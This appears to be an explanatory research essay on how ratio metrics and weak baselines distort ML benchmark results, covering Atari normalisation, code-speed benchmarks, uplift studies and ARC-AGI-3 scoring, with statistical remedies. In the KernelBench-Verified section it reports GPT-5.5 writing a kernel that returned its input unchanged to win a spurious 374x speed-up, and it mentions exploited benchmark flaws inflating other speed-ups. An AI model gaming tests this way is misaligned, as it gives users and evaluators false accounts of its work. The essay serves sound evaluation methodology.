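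The medians varied so much that a researcher could easily have ranked two algorithms in the wrong order. Reducing the uncertainty to an acceptable level took 50 to 100 runs, far more than most research groups can do. Even two medians for the same algorithm, each computed from a different 100 runs, could differ by 20%.

The median was also biased with few runs, because each game's average is noisy and the median of noisy averages differs systematically from the median of the true ones. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs. That is more than a third of the improvement researchers wanted to detect, which was SPR's average advantage of 0.08 over a rival.

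The median also leaves out most of the data. With 26 games, it is the average of the 13th and 14th ranked results, so an algorithm could score zero on its 12 worst games without changing it.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead. An evaluator pools the runs from all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the evaluator drops 65 runs at each end and averages the remaining 130. The interquartile mean is much less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean, and evaluators can detect a given improvement with far fewer runs than they would need using the median.

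However, trimming removes only extreme scores, so a small denominator still adds noise to the average when its game's score falls in the middle half. Suppose one run on each of eight games gives scores of −0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 4 and 50. The mean is 7.0 and the interquartile mean is 0.60. If the game with a score of 0.5 is Double Dunk, one more point there raises that score to 0.95 and the interquartile mean to 0.71. One more point on Private Eye would leave the interquartile mean at 0.60.

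Trimming also discards real information. An algorithm that learned to play the bottom two games a little better would get no credit unless those scores reached the middle half. Agarwal and colleagues found a related disagreement on the 55-game set, where recent algorithms did better on the median and interquartile mean but seemed to do worse on games below human level, as measured by the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a score of 1. This metric treats a score of 50 the same as a score of 1, so success on one game can't make up for failure on another.

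Agarwal and colleagues did recommend changing the denominator in one case. Researchers using Procgen, a set of 16 game-like tasks, often divide by the score of a standard algorithm called PPO. A few tasks then produce very high ratios and largely determine the mean. Agarwal and colleagues advise rescaling scores between each task's estimated minimum and maximum instead, which deals with the cause of the high ratios.

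### World records as the ceiling

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde made a similar proposal for Atari in 2019. They argued that beating an ordinary human player does not make an algorithm superhuman, and suggested using the human world record as the ceiling. Hafner and colleagues, who developed DreamerV2, also set any score above the record to 1 before averaging.

| Game | World record | Gap from random play | Human player's score on this scale |
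|---|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 21 | 39.6 | 5.6% |
| James Bond | 45,550 | 45,521 | 0.6% |
| Private Eye | 101,800 | 101,775 | 68% |

Normalising by the record instead of the human level makes the denominator on Double Dunk 18 times larger, so one point adds 0.025 to the normalised score instead of 0.45. On James Bond, a score of 50 times the human level becomes 30% of the record. With scores capped at 1, no game can add more than 1/55 to the mean over 55 games.

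Normalising by the world record has the same drawback as normalising sparse autoencoder scores by zero ablation, because a large denominator compresses real differences. Progressing from random play to ordinary human level raises an algorithm's score by only 0.006 on James Bond but by 0.68 on Private Eye, over 100 times as much. A world record also depends on how many people have tried to break it and for how long, which has little to do with how hard the game is for a machine. It is still the better ceiling for testing whether algorithms surpass the best humans. The ordinary human score is more informative about early progress, provided that the gap between it and the random score isn't as small as on Double Dunk.

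### Averages in code-speed benchmarks

The old argument about computer speeds has come up again with benchmarks that test how well AI agents can make software faster. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks built from improvements that expert programmers had made to ten codebases. Each task has several speed tests, and a code change can make one test faster and another slower.

Shetty and colleagues average the speed-ups within a task by the harmonic mean. Their reason is that a geometric mean lets an agent hide damage behind one spectacular gain:

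| Speed-ups on two tests | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.2 |

They also considered a geometric mean with a penalty for variation between tests, but rejected it because a large gain on a minor test shouldn't lower the score.

The harmonic mean is good for catching slowdowns, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how much time a user would save. If the first test originally took 0.01 seconds and the second took 100 seconds, each would now take 0.1 seconds. The total time would fall 500-fold, from 100.01 seconds to 0.2, even though the harmonic mean of the speedups is about 0.2, which corresponds to a fivefold slowdown.

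GSO scores each task as pass or fail instead of averaging ratios across tasks. An agent passes a task if its code gives correct results and reaches at least 95% of the speed of the expert's version, and the main score is the share of tasks passed. No single task can add more than 1/102 to that score. The disadvantage is that an agent at 94% of the expert's speed on every task would score zero, and one that was ten times as fast as the expert would get no extra credit.

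Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, kept the ratio because they wanted to reward agents for surpassing experts. Their benchmark has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. On each task they divide the agent's speed-up by the expert's, then take the harmonic mean of these ratios, citing Smith. If the agent's change breaks the code, they score it as if the agent had changed nothing. They also raise any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001.

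The experts' own speed-ups vary so much that some summary is necessary. Their harmonic mean is 2.64, but the largest, on one task, is about 249,000. That task alone adds about 500 to an arithmetic mean over 498 tasks, so the average expert speed-up is either 2.64 or at least about 500, depending on which mean is used.

The harmonic mean has the opposite weakness, since it gives most weight to the worst results. An agent that equalled the expert on all 498 tasks would score 1, but scoring the lower limit of 0.001 on one of them would reduce its harmonic mean to 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33. Without the lower limit, a failure on the task with the 249,000-fold speed-up would reduce it to 0.002.

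The published scores show how much this could matter. Dividing 498, the number of tasks, by a model's harmonic mean gives the sum of the reciprocals of its ratios. A task at the lower limit adds 1,000 to that sum.

| Model | Harmonic mean | Sum of reciprocals | Tasks where it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.225 | 2,213 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 3,172 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 3,365 | 52% |
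| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 4,882 | 47% |

Claude 4.5 Opus leads the 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested. Its sum is between 2,000 and 3,000, so at most two of its tasks can be at the lower limit. That sum is 1,152 lower than GPT-5.2's. If GPT-5.2 was at the limit on one task, matching the expert on that task would have raised its score from 0.148 to 0.21, most of the way to first place. The published totals don't show whether the gap between the two models came from one or two such tasks or from moderate differences on many tasks.

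Using the median instead of the harmonic mean would change the order. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of tasks, more often than any other model, so its median ratio must be above 1, while the median for Claude 4.5 Opus must be at most 1. GPT-5.2 is therefore faster than the expert by the median, but reaches only 15% of the expert's level by the harmonic mean. A user who fears a severe slow-down or a missed opportunity has reason to prefer the harmonic mean, but it is a poor guide to how the model performs on a typical task.

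Ma and colleagues report that the score varies by less than 0.5% between repeated measurements, and conclude that the differences in rank reflect real differences in ability. The small variation rules out timing noise as the explanation, but not chance differences between attempts. Each model had only one try at each task, and a second try could turn a ratio of 0.001 into 1.

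## Weak references in speed-up and uplift claims

An evaluator can measure a reference quantity precisely and still have a poor standard of comparison. For example, even a modest rewrite will look impressive beside a needlessly slow program, no matter how precisely the evaluator timed it. The problem affects speed-ups, which compare running times, and uplift, which is how much better people or systems perform with a new tool.

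### Ratio, difference and odds ratio

Suppose a new method succeeds on 30% of tasks. That is three times the success rate of a baseline at 10%, 30 times that of one at 1%, and 300 times that of one at 0.1%. The ratio grows without limit as the baseline's success rate approaches zero, even though the new method stays the same. The difference grows only from 20 to 29.9 percentage points across these baselines and can never exceed 30.

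A strong baseline, by contrast, limits how large the ratio can be. If the baseline success rate is 40%, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

The odds ratio is a common alternative. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a 60% rate gives odds of 1.5 and a 40% rate gives odds of 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25.

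| Measure | Rise from 1% to 3% | Rise from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of success rates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 2 points | 20 points |
| Odds ratio | 3.06 | 2.25 |
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The rise from 1% to 3% is the larger improvement when measured by the ratio of success rates, but it is only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other. Someone who plans to use the method on 1,000 tasks would gain 20 successes in the first case and 200 in the second, so the difference is more useful to them than the ratio.

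The ratio also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. The rise from 1% to 3% triples the successes but removes only 2% of the failures. The odds ratio avoids this inconsistency, since swapping success and failure turns 3.06 into 1/3.06. But it is easy to misread as a ratio of success rates. A rise from 40% to 60% has an odds ratio of 2.25, yet it makes success only 1.5 times as likely. The odds ratio also grows without limit as the baseline approaches zero, so it doesn't solve the problem of a weak reference.

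### Thirty times better than a baseline near zero

The interpretability paper *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) has a headline ratio of this kind. It covers 33 language models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as instilling false facts about baking. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text, then turns the difference into related words and sample text. An AI agent used these results to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, while baseline agents could only chat with the models.

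According to the paper's abstract, the agent with the lens was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. A grader model scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the shares of answers that reached each grade match these claims.

| | Agent with the lens | Best baseline agent | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad purpose (grade 2 or higher) | 91% | 39% | 2.3 | 52 points |
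| Specific details (grade 4 or higher) | 30% | 1% | 30 | 29 points |

The ratio is 13 times as large for the details as for the broad purpose, but the percentage-point gain is only slightly more than half as large.

The ratio of 30 is also fragile. The other three shares correspond to 30, 13 and 10 of the 33 models, but 1% can't be a whole number of models, because one model would be 3%. Minder and colleagues ran each agent five times on every model, so the 1% may be a share of 165 runs, which would mean one or two successes. The ratio would be about 50 with one success and about 25 with two, while the difference would be between 29 and 30 points in both cases.

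The lens clearly helped. The agent with the lens could send the models only five prompts, compared with 50 for the best baseline agent, and even with no prompts the lens led to specific details 24% of the time. But a reader who sees only "30 times better" could easily miss that the agent with the lens failed to reach grade 4 on 70% of the models.

### Nine completions in a laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial with a well-chosen reference, but so few people succeeded that the ratio was very imprecise. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that model the steps for producing a virus.

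The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, which sounds as if the models made novices a fifth less likely to succeed. The table shows how the ratio would change with slightly different results.

| Completions with language models | Completions with internet only | Ratio |
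|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 4 (actual result) | 5 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.18 |

Two more completions would have turned a reduction of 21% into an increase of 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. The groups differ by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.8 points.

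Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to also combine the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This doesn't contradict the ratio of 0.79, since each estimate lies within the other's interval. For the core sequence, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, again with an interval that includes 1.

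Even if the true ratio were 1.42, its practical importance would depend on the task. A success rate of 6.6% would rise to about 9.3%, a gain of less than three percentage points. On cell culture, where 55% of the internet group succeeded, the same ratio would raise the rate to 78%, a gain of 23 points. The actual rate with language models was 69%. On a task where 75% of people succeed without help, a ratio of 1.42 is impossible because it would put the success rate above 100%.

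### How the starting code sets a speed-up

A speed-up is the old running time divided by the new one. Its upper limit depends on how slow the old code was, because the hardware needs some minimum time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates that an Nvidia H100 chip needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in a common 16-bit format. The maximum speed-up is therefore about 1.4 if the old code takes 0.2 milliseconds, but about 14 if it takes 2 milliseconds.

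*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write fast kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips (GPUs). It defines the speed-up on each of its 250 tasks as the running time of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, divided by the running time of the model's kernel.

KernelBench compares the same kernels with ordinary and compiled PyTorch. On tasks with a single operation, DeepSeek R1's kernels were correct and faster than ordinary PyTorch 12% of the time, but correct and faster than compiled PyTorch 38% of the time. Compiling usually makes code faster, but its overhead could slow down small tasks, which made compiled PyTorch the easier reference to beat. On tasks with several operations, the two figures were almost the same, at 36% and 37%.

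Very short tasks also hid real differences. On an H100, dozens of tasks took microseconds, and launching a kernel could take longer than the calculation. Suppose launching takes 0.010 milliseconds and calculating takes 0.003. A kernel that calculates twice as fast would take 0.0115 milliseconds in total instead of 0.013, a speed-up of only 1.13. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab therefore enlarged the tasks, and the time for one of them rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds, which makes a launch time of 0.010 milliseconds negligible.

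Other corrections have reduced published speed-ups considerably. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13× for its own system on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with exploitable flaws reduced the average to 1.49×. Those flaws had given some kernels false speed-ups of 50× to 120×.

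*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that KernelBench ran its PyTorch reference with TF32 turned off. This setting makes matrix multiplication up to eight times as fast on recent Nvidia chips, with a small loss of precision, and users can turn it on with one line of code. A kernel could therefore show a large speed-up over the reference just by using TF32.

They also tested the kernels on additional inputs, because some kernels worked only on the standard ones. One task was to replace all negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which produced a speed-up of 374. Its output was correct on the standard inputs because they contained no negative numbers.

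The table shows GPT-5.5's average speed-up on tasks with several operations.

| Reference and tests | Average speed-up |
|---|---|
| TF32 off, standard inputs | 1.67 |
| TF32 on, standard inputs | 0.88 |
| TF32 on, additional inputs too | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same kernels, and the average fell from 1.67 to 0.88 because turning on TF32 made PyTorch about 1.9 times as fast (1.67/0.88). Across all tasks, the two corrections together reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.43 to 0.88.

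GPT-5.5 beat the faster reference on 65% of the tasks with several operations, although a reader could take its average of 0.85 to mean that most of its kernels were slower than PyTorch. The average is below 1 because the kernels that lost were slower by larger factors than the others were faster. Each result is also the best of five attempts, so a user who asked only once would do worse.

The better reference depends on the user. A developer who already uses TF32 gains nothing from a kernel that only turns it on, while one who needs full precision can't use TF32 at all. Zhang and colleagues also ran the tasks in a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default. In that format, GPT-5.5's average speed-up on tasks with several operations was 1.63, so the 0.85 figure doesn't show that the model is generally unable to beat optimised code.

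### Training code that runs 52 times as fast

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a much larger speed-up. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4.

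| | Speed-up | Time for a run that took 60 minutes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Skilled human after 4–8 hours | 4 | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 52 | 1.2 minutes | 58.8 minutes |

Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and considers the comparison between models more informative. Both models' speed-ups are measured against the same starting time, so Mythos Preview's code is about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's (52/3). If Anthropic had started with code that was already four times as fast, and the final programs had been the same, the three speed-ups would have been 0.75, 1 and 13, but the ratio between the two models would still have been about 17.

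The comparison with a human, unlike the comparison between models, depends on how long the person works. A researcher could reach a speed-up of 4 in about a working day, and might well improve on it with more time. The result still shows that Mythos Preview does far better on this task than a skilled person can in a day.

It doesn't show that research is 52 times as fast. Even if the same speed-up were possible on real training code, researchers also have to choose experiments, interpret results and review code. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when a share s of the total time becomes k times as fast:

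overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose running training code takes up 30% of a research project. Making the code four times as fast makes the whole project 1.29 times as fast, and making the code 52 times as fast raises this only to 1.42. Even if the code ran instantly, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast. Anthropic has already met a similar bottleneck, as its engineers struggle to review all the code that Claude helps produce.

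Anthropic's more direct evidence on research speed is much less dramatic. In March 2026 the company polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Nobody measured the reference, which is the work staff imagine they would have done without AI.

### Human action counts in ARC-AGI-3

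Human performance can also be a questionable reference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores each level that an agent completes by its number of actions:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels have more weight in the score for each game.

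The human number comes from a small group of first-time players, usually 10 to 15 volunteers for each public game. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and uses the upper median, which is third place out of four or five. It leaves out everyone who failed the level, so the reference describes only successful players.

This matters most on hard levels. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only two of the 12 people who played the game sp80 completed all six levels. Under the foundation's rule, the slower of those two sets the reference for the last level. The median player completed only two levels, which could earn at most 14% of the game's total score (3/21, with the levels weighted from 1 to 6). A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player rather than a typical player.

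Squaring makes the choice of reference player more important. The foundation originally used the second-best player on each level, but switched to the median in April 2026 because an early lucky choice could have too much influence. Suppose the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 13. An agent that needed 26 actions would score 15% with the old reference and 25% with the new one. In practice, this change and a higher cap together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

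The foundation squares the ratio to penalise inefficient play more heavily. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% instead of 50%, and an agent that takes ten times as many actions scores 1%. The score is therefore not the agent's efficiency as a share of human efficiency. Raising a level score from 25% to 50% requires 29% fewer actions, whereas doubling the unsquared ratio would require 50% fewer.

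An extra action also lowers the score more on a short level. If the human needed five actions, one extra action reduces the score from 100% to 69%. If the human needed 50, it reduces the score only to 96%. The lower weight on early levels partly offsets this, since short levels tend to come first.

The foundation limits each level score to 115% to prevent one shortcut from dominating the result. Without a limit, an agent that found a way to finish in 2 actions a level that took the human 20 would score 10,000%. The formula in the foundation's report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%. *VISTA* (2026), a study of agents on the same benchmark, describes the official scoring program as applying the limit after squaring, which matches the stated maximum.

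ARC Prize says that an AI with a total score of 100% has matched the median human's efficiency on every level, but the 115% limit makes this untrue. In a game with five levels, an agent that scores 115% on the first four needs only 70% on the last and hardest level to reach 100% overall. It could therefore take about 20% more actions than the median human on that level.

momom2 argues in a forum comment (*momom2's shortform*) that the penalties and limits make the benchmark close to a pass-or-fail test. This is an exaggeration, because an agent that takes 50% more actions than the human still scores 44% on a level. But the limit does hide differences above the human level, since an agent that needs half as many actions as the human gets the same score as one that needs 10% fewer.

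Changing the formula's reference changes what the score means. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies the formula to a set of mazes, but replaces the human count with 70% of the maximum number of steps. An agent that solves a maze using every permitted step scores 49%. The paper states that this reference is not a calibrated human baseline. Readers could otherwise assume it is, because the metric's name, RHAE70, comes from "Relative Human Action Efficiency".

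### When a ratio describes the effect better

Ratios suit processes in which effects multiply. Suppose one improvement makes a program twice as fast and another, independent one makes it three times as fast. Together they make it six times as fast, cutting a 60-minute run to 10 minutes. The twofold improvement saves 30 minutes if applied first but only 10 if applied second, because the run has already fallen to 20 minutes. Its speed-up is 2 in both cases, so the ratio describes the improvement better than the time saved does.

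When a project succeeds only if every step succeeds, the percentage points gained by improving one step depend on the other steps. Suppose a tool raises the success rate of one step from 40% to 60%. If the chance of completing all the other steps is 10%, the overall success rate rises from 4% to 6%. If that chance is 90%, the overall rate rises from 36% to 54%. The tool multiplies overall success by 1.5 in both cases, but it adds two points in the first and 18 in the second. A tool that adds only a few points can therefore still be useful when another step is the bottleneck.

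Relative effects often carry over to new settings better than absolute differences do. If a second GPU takes twice as long over everything, an improvement that saves 10 milliseconds on the first will save 20 on the second, but the speed-up will be the same. Real hardware is less regular than this. Ouyang and colleagues found that kernels for single operations had similar speed-ups on different GPUs, but results varied more on tasks with several operations. On those tasks, DeepSeek R1's kernels beat PyTorch 36% of the time with one GPU and 47% with another.

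A relative effect on people can also carry over from one population to another, but only if the evaluator applies the ratio to the right outcome. Suppose a tool prevents a quarter of failures among both novices and experts. The failure rate falls from 80% to 60% for novices and from 8% to 6% for experts, a ratio of 0.75 in both groups. The ratio of success rates, however, is 2 for novices and 1.02 for experts, so an evaluator who saw success double among novices would be badly wrong to expect the same among experts.

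## Choosing a denominator and checking it

An evaluator can catch most of these problems with seven checks, starting before anyone has seen the ratios.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the question and what 0 and 1 mean | A ratio that measures the wrong thing |
| 2. Fit a line of measurement against reference and inspect its intercept | Division that leaves in, or introduces, dependence on the reference |
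| 3. Plot the numerator, denominator and difference beside the ratio | A peak or trend that comes from the denominator |
| 4. Express each denominator in standard errors and apply a threshold set in advance | Ratios that are mostly noise, and exclusions chosen to suit the result |
| 5. Resample both parts together to get intervals | False precision |
| 6. Recompute with a second defensible reference | A ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice |
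| 7. Shuffle the numerators, then simulate data with a known peak | Patterns that the method produces by itself, and real peaks that it misses |

### What 0 and 1 mean

The evaluator should be able to say what a score of 1 means in terms a user would care about. If the reference is the effect of a random alteration, 1 means the chosen alteration has no more effect than a random one, and 0 means it has no effect. The score doesn't measure the size of the change in the output.

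Dividing a score can change what it measures without anyone noticing. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) uses a keyword-based score for "other-recognition", on which Qwen3 averaged 114.9 in Japanese and 122.6 in English. Per 1,000 characters, the order reversed, with 5.05 in Japanese and 2.72 in English, because the English outputs had about twice as many characters. The division was meant to correct for length, but Japanese usually needs fewer characters than English to say the same thing, so 1,000 characters usually hold more content in Japanese.

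The units also need checking. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) corrects its earlier version, which reported a 145-fold improvement in a variance ratio between the smallest and largest Pythia models. The denominator was the fourth power of a distance, so the units didn't cancel. The larger model had eight times as many dimensions, which alone accounted for a factor of 64 and left a factor of about 2.3.

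Sometimes it is best to replace the ratio with a unit that readers already understand. OpenAI's researchers did this when they expressed the damage a sparse autoencoder does to a model as an equivalent loss of training compute.

### Testing for proportionality

A plain ratio needs a zero intercept. To check for one, the evaluator fits

measurement = a + b × reference

across the tasks or layers. An intercept a of 0.02 adds only 0.1 to the ratio when the reference is 0.20, but 2 when it is 0.01. For a gap-closed score, the evaluator should fit the line to the two differences, score minus floor and ceiling minus floor.

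A ratio can depend on its denominator even when the intercept is not significantly different from zero, which is the test some researchers use to justify keeping the ratio. In ten invented pairs of numbers from Allison and colleagues, the intercept is 2.19 (p = 0.061), so the ratio passes at the usual cutoff of 0.05. Yet the ratio is significantly correlated with its denominator (p = 0.032). Allison and colleagues suggest a higher cutoff for the intercept, such as 0.20, but had not tested how well it works. It is safer to also plot the ratio against its denominator and look for a trend.

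Noise in the reference can also create a false intercept, because it flattens the fitted line. Suppose the measurement is exactly twice the true reference, the references average 0.10, and a fifth of their observed variance is sampling error. The fitted slope then falls from 2 to 1.6, and the intercept rises from 0 to 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04.

### Using the reference as a covariate

Kronmal recommended avoiding ratios in regression analyses. The usual alternative is to leave the measurement undivided and include the reference as a covariate, meaning an additional explanatory variable. To compare two training methods, an evaluator could fit

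measurement = a + b × reference + c × method + error

where "method" is 0 for one method and 1 for the other. The coefficient c estimates the difference between the methods at the same value of the reference. The intercept doesn't have to be zero, and the data determine b. Subtracting the reference instead would amount to fixing b at 1, and ignoring it would amount to fixing b at 0.

If the relationship is multiplicative, the evaluator can take the logarithm of both the measurement and the reference. Nakagawa, Kar and colleagues (2017), in *Divide and conquer?*, recommend this for biological traits, which often follow a power of body size. Fixing the slope b at 1 then gives the logarithm of the ratio. If b is actually 0.5, the measurement only doubles when the reference quadruples, so the plain ratio halves.

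Mooldijk and colleagues show how much the choice can matter, using blood pressure data from 5,922 people. When body mass index was the only measure of size, an extra kilogram appeared to raise blood pressure more in short people (0.22 mm Hg) than in tall people (0.16 mm Hg), because dividing weight by height squared makes the effect of a kilogram shrink with height. When they instead included weight, height and the product of the two, the pattern reversed, with 0.16 mm Hg in short people and 0.23 mm Hg in tall people.

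Covariate adjustment fails if the training method changes the reference. Suppose one method makes a model more sensitive to every alteration, including random ones. Comparing methods at equal sensitivity to random alterations removes part of that method's effect. The estimated effect can shrink, disappear or reverse, which statisticians call Lord's paradox. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest leaving the reference out, or first subtracting each group's average from it. Both options estimate the method's total effect, but not how much of it is separate from the change in the reference. Mooldijk and colleagues suggest analysing the effects on the numerator and the denominator separately.

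The adjustment also misleads if the two methods have different slopes, because the difference between them then changes with the reference and c can't describe it. If the reference is noisy, the adjustment is too small. With only six layers, the data may not determine the line well enough to adjust for anything.

Modelling the parts separately isn't always necessary. *The marginality principle revisited* discusses heart rate, which is the number of beats divided by the measurement time. If a nurse counts every patient's pulse for 15 seconds, the time doesn't vary, so it can't act as a covariate and the rate is the count multiplied by four.

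### Plotting both parts and setting a threshold

Mooldijk and colleagues also describe a ratio that misled researchers because they did not examine its parts. It divides the width of the retina's small arteries by that of its small veins, and researchers read a low value as a sign of narrowed arteries. The ratio's associations with cardiovascular disease later turned out to come partly from wider veins.

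Plotting the undivided values can also reveal differences in scale. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* plots the raw change in score from patching each layer. The changes were about ten times smaller in a model that averages all its tokens before comparing texts than in one that compares individual tokens. A recovery score can't show this difference because it divides each model's changes by that model's own gap.

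The evaluator should then divide each denominator by its standard error. A threshold of 4 is reasonable, since ratios are roughly normally distributed above it. The evaluator needs to choose the threshold before seeing the ratios, because otherwise they could use it to remove inconvenient results. Some weak denominators will still pass because sampling error raised them. If there is enough data, the evaluator can use half to decide which items pass and the other half to calculate their ratios.

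If many items fail, improving the measurement is better than lowering the threshold. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced pass-or-fail scoring with the model's loss per byte on the right answer. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (programming tasks). However, the new score measures something slightly different, because a model can give the right answer a higher probability without getting more questions right.

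### Intervals and a second reference

An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in a ratio with the bootstrap, calculating the numerator and denominator from the same draw of questions each time. The interval then accounts for the errors in both and their covariance. For a claim about a ranking or a peak, the evaluator should recalculate every item in each draw and count how often the same item comes first. If the denominator is close to zero, Fieller's interval is safer.

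Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks by comparing how ten models ranked under each benchmark's original procedure and under a standardised one. Every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of 5,000 paired resamples of the questions. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain these shifts, but resampling questions doesn't measure how much a model's answers would vary on a second attempt.

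A second reference should be one a critic could reasonably prefer, such as mean ablation instead of zero ablation. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows the value of this check with 50 small language models trained on translations of the same text in ten languages. The ranking of the languages changed greatly with the metric. When the metric divided loss by the number of text units, such as characters or bytes, engineering choices largely predicted the ranking. With translated text, an evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the total loss on each sentence.

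Kendall's τ is a convenient way to check whether normalising a metric changes a ranking. It is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) ranks 26 methods for forecasting how a training run will continue. The ranking by average error and the ranking by that error divided by the error from repeating the last value had an average τ of 0.90, so about 95% of pairs kept their order. The forecast's error at the end of the run, divided by the run's final value, was much less reliable. On one group of runs, τ was 0.24, so about 62% of pairs kept their order, because several runs ended near zero.

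The top methods can change even when τ is high. The error ratio and three other measures of error produced similar rankings, but they agreed on the top three methods in only three of ten comparisons. An evaluator who claims that one method is the best should therefore report whether it stays in first place.

### Null tests and simulations

*Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* retells a story that Karl Pearson used to illustrate the need for a null test. An imp secretly mixes up the bones from a collection of skeletons. A biologist then divides the lengths of two leg bones by the length of an arm bone from what he thinks is the same skeleton, and finds that the ratios are highly correlated. Since the bones were mixed up, the correlation can't show that they belong together.

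An evaluator can check a peak in a layer-by-layer ratio by repeatedly shuffling the numerators among the layers, leaving the denominators in place, and recalculating the ratios. If the peak usually lands on the same layer, the denominators determine its location.

Random data can serve the same purpose. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* found that one of its ratios mainly measured the effect of k-means clustering on any cloud of points that is more spread out in some directions than others. What the model had learned raised the ratio to only 1.1 to 1.75 times its value on random data.

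A null test shows how easily the method finds a false peak. To test whether it also detects real peaks, the evaluator simulates true values with a peak at a known layer, adds noise of the measured size and runs the whole analysis many times.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows the results of applying seven common remedies to layers 4 and 6 of the six-layer example, in which a researcher divides the effect of a chosen alteration by the effect of a random one (the reference). The chosen alteration has an effect of 0.36 at layer 4 and 0.10 at layer 6, and the reference is 0.18 at layer 4 and 0.01 at layer 6.

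| Remedy | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | What it assumes | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ratio) | 2.0 | 10 | Proportionality and a well-measured reference | The size of both parts |
| Difference | 0.18 | 0.09 | A raw point is worth the same at every layer | Relative size |
| Natural log of the ratio | 0.69 | 2.30 | Both parts are positive and effects multiply | The size of both parts |
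| One fixed denominator (the average reference, 0.117) | 3.1 | 0.9 | One reference suits every layer | How the reference varies |
| Pooling all six layers | 1.9 for all | 1.9 for all | Only the total matters | Differences between layers, and errors that cancel |
| Adding 0.05 to each denominator | 1.6 | 1.7 | Extreme ratios are probably noise | How far the constant decides the ranking |
| Clipping at 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Differences above the limit don't matter | How far a score exceeds the limit |
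| Excluding references below 4 standard errors | 2.0 | – | The excluded layers resemble the others | A change in what the result describes |

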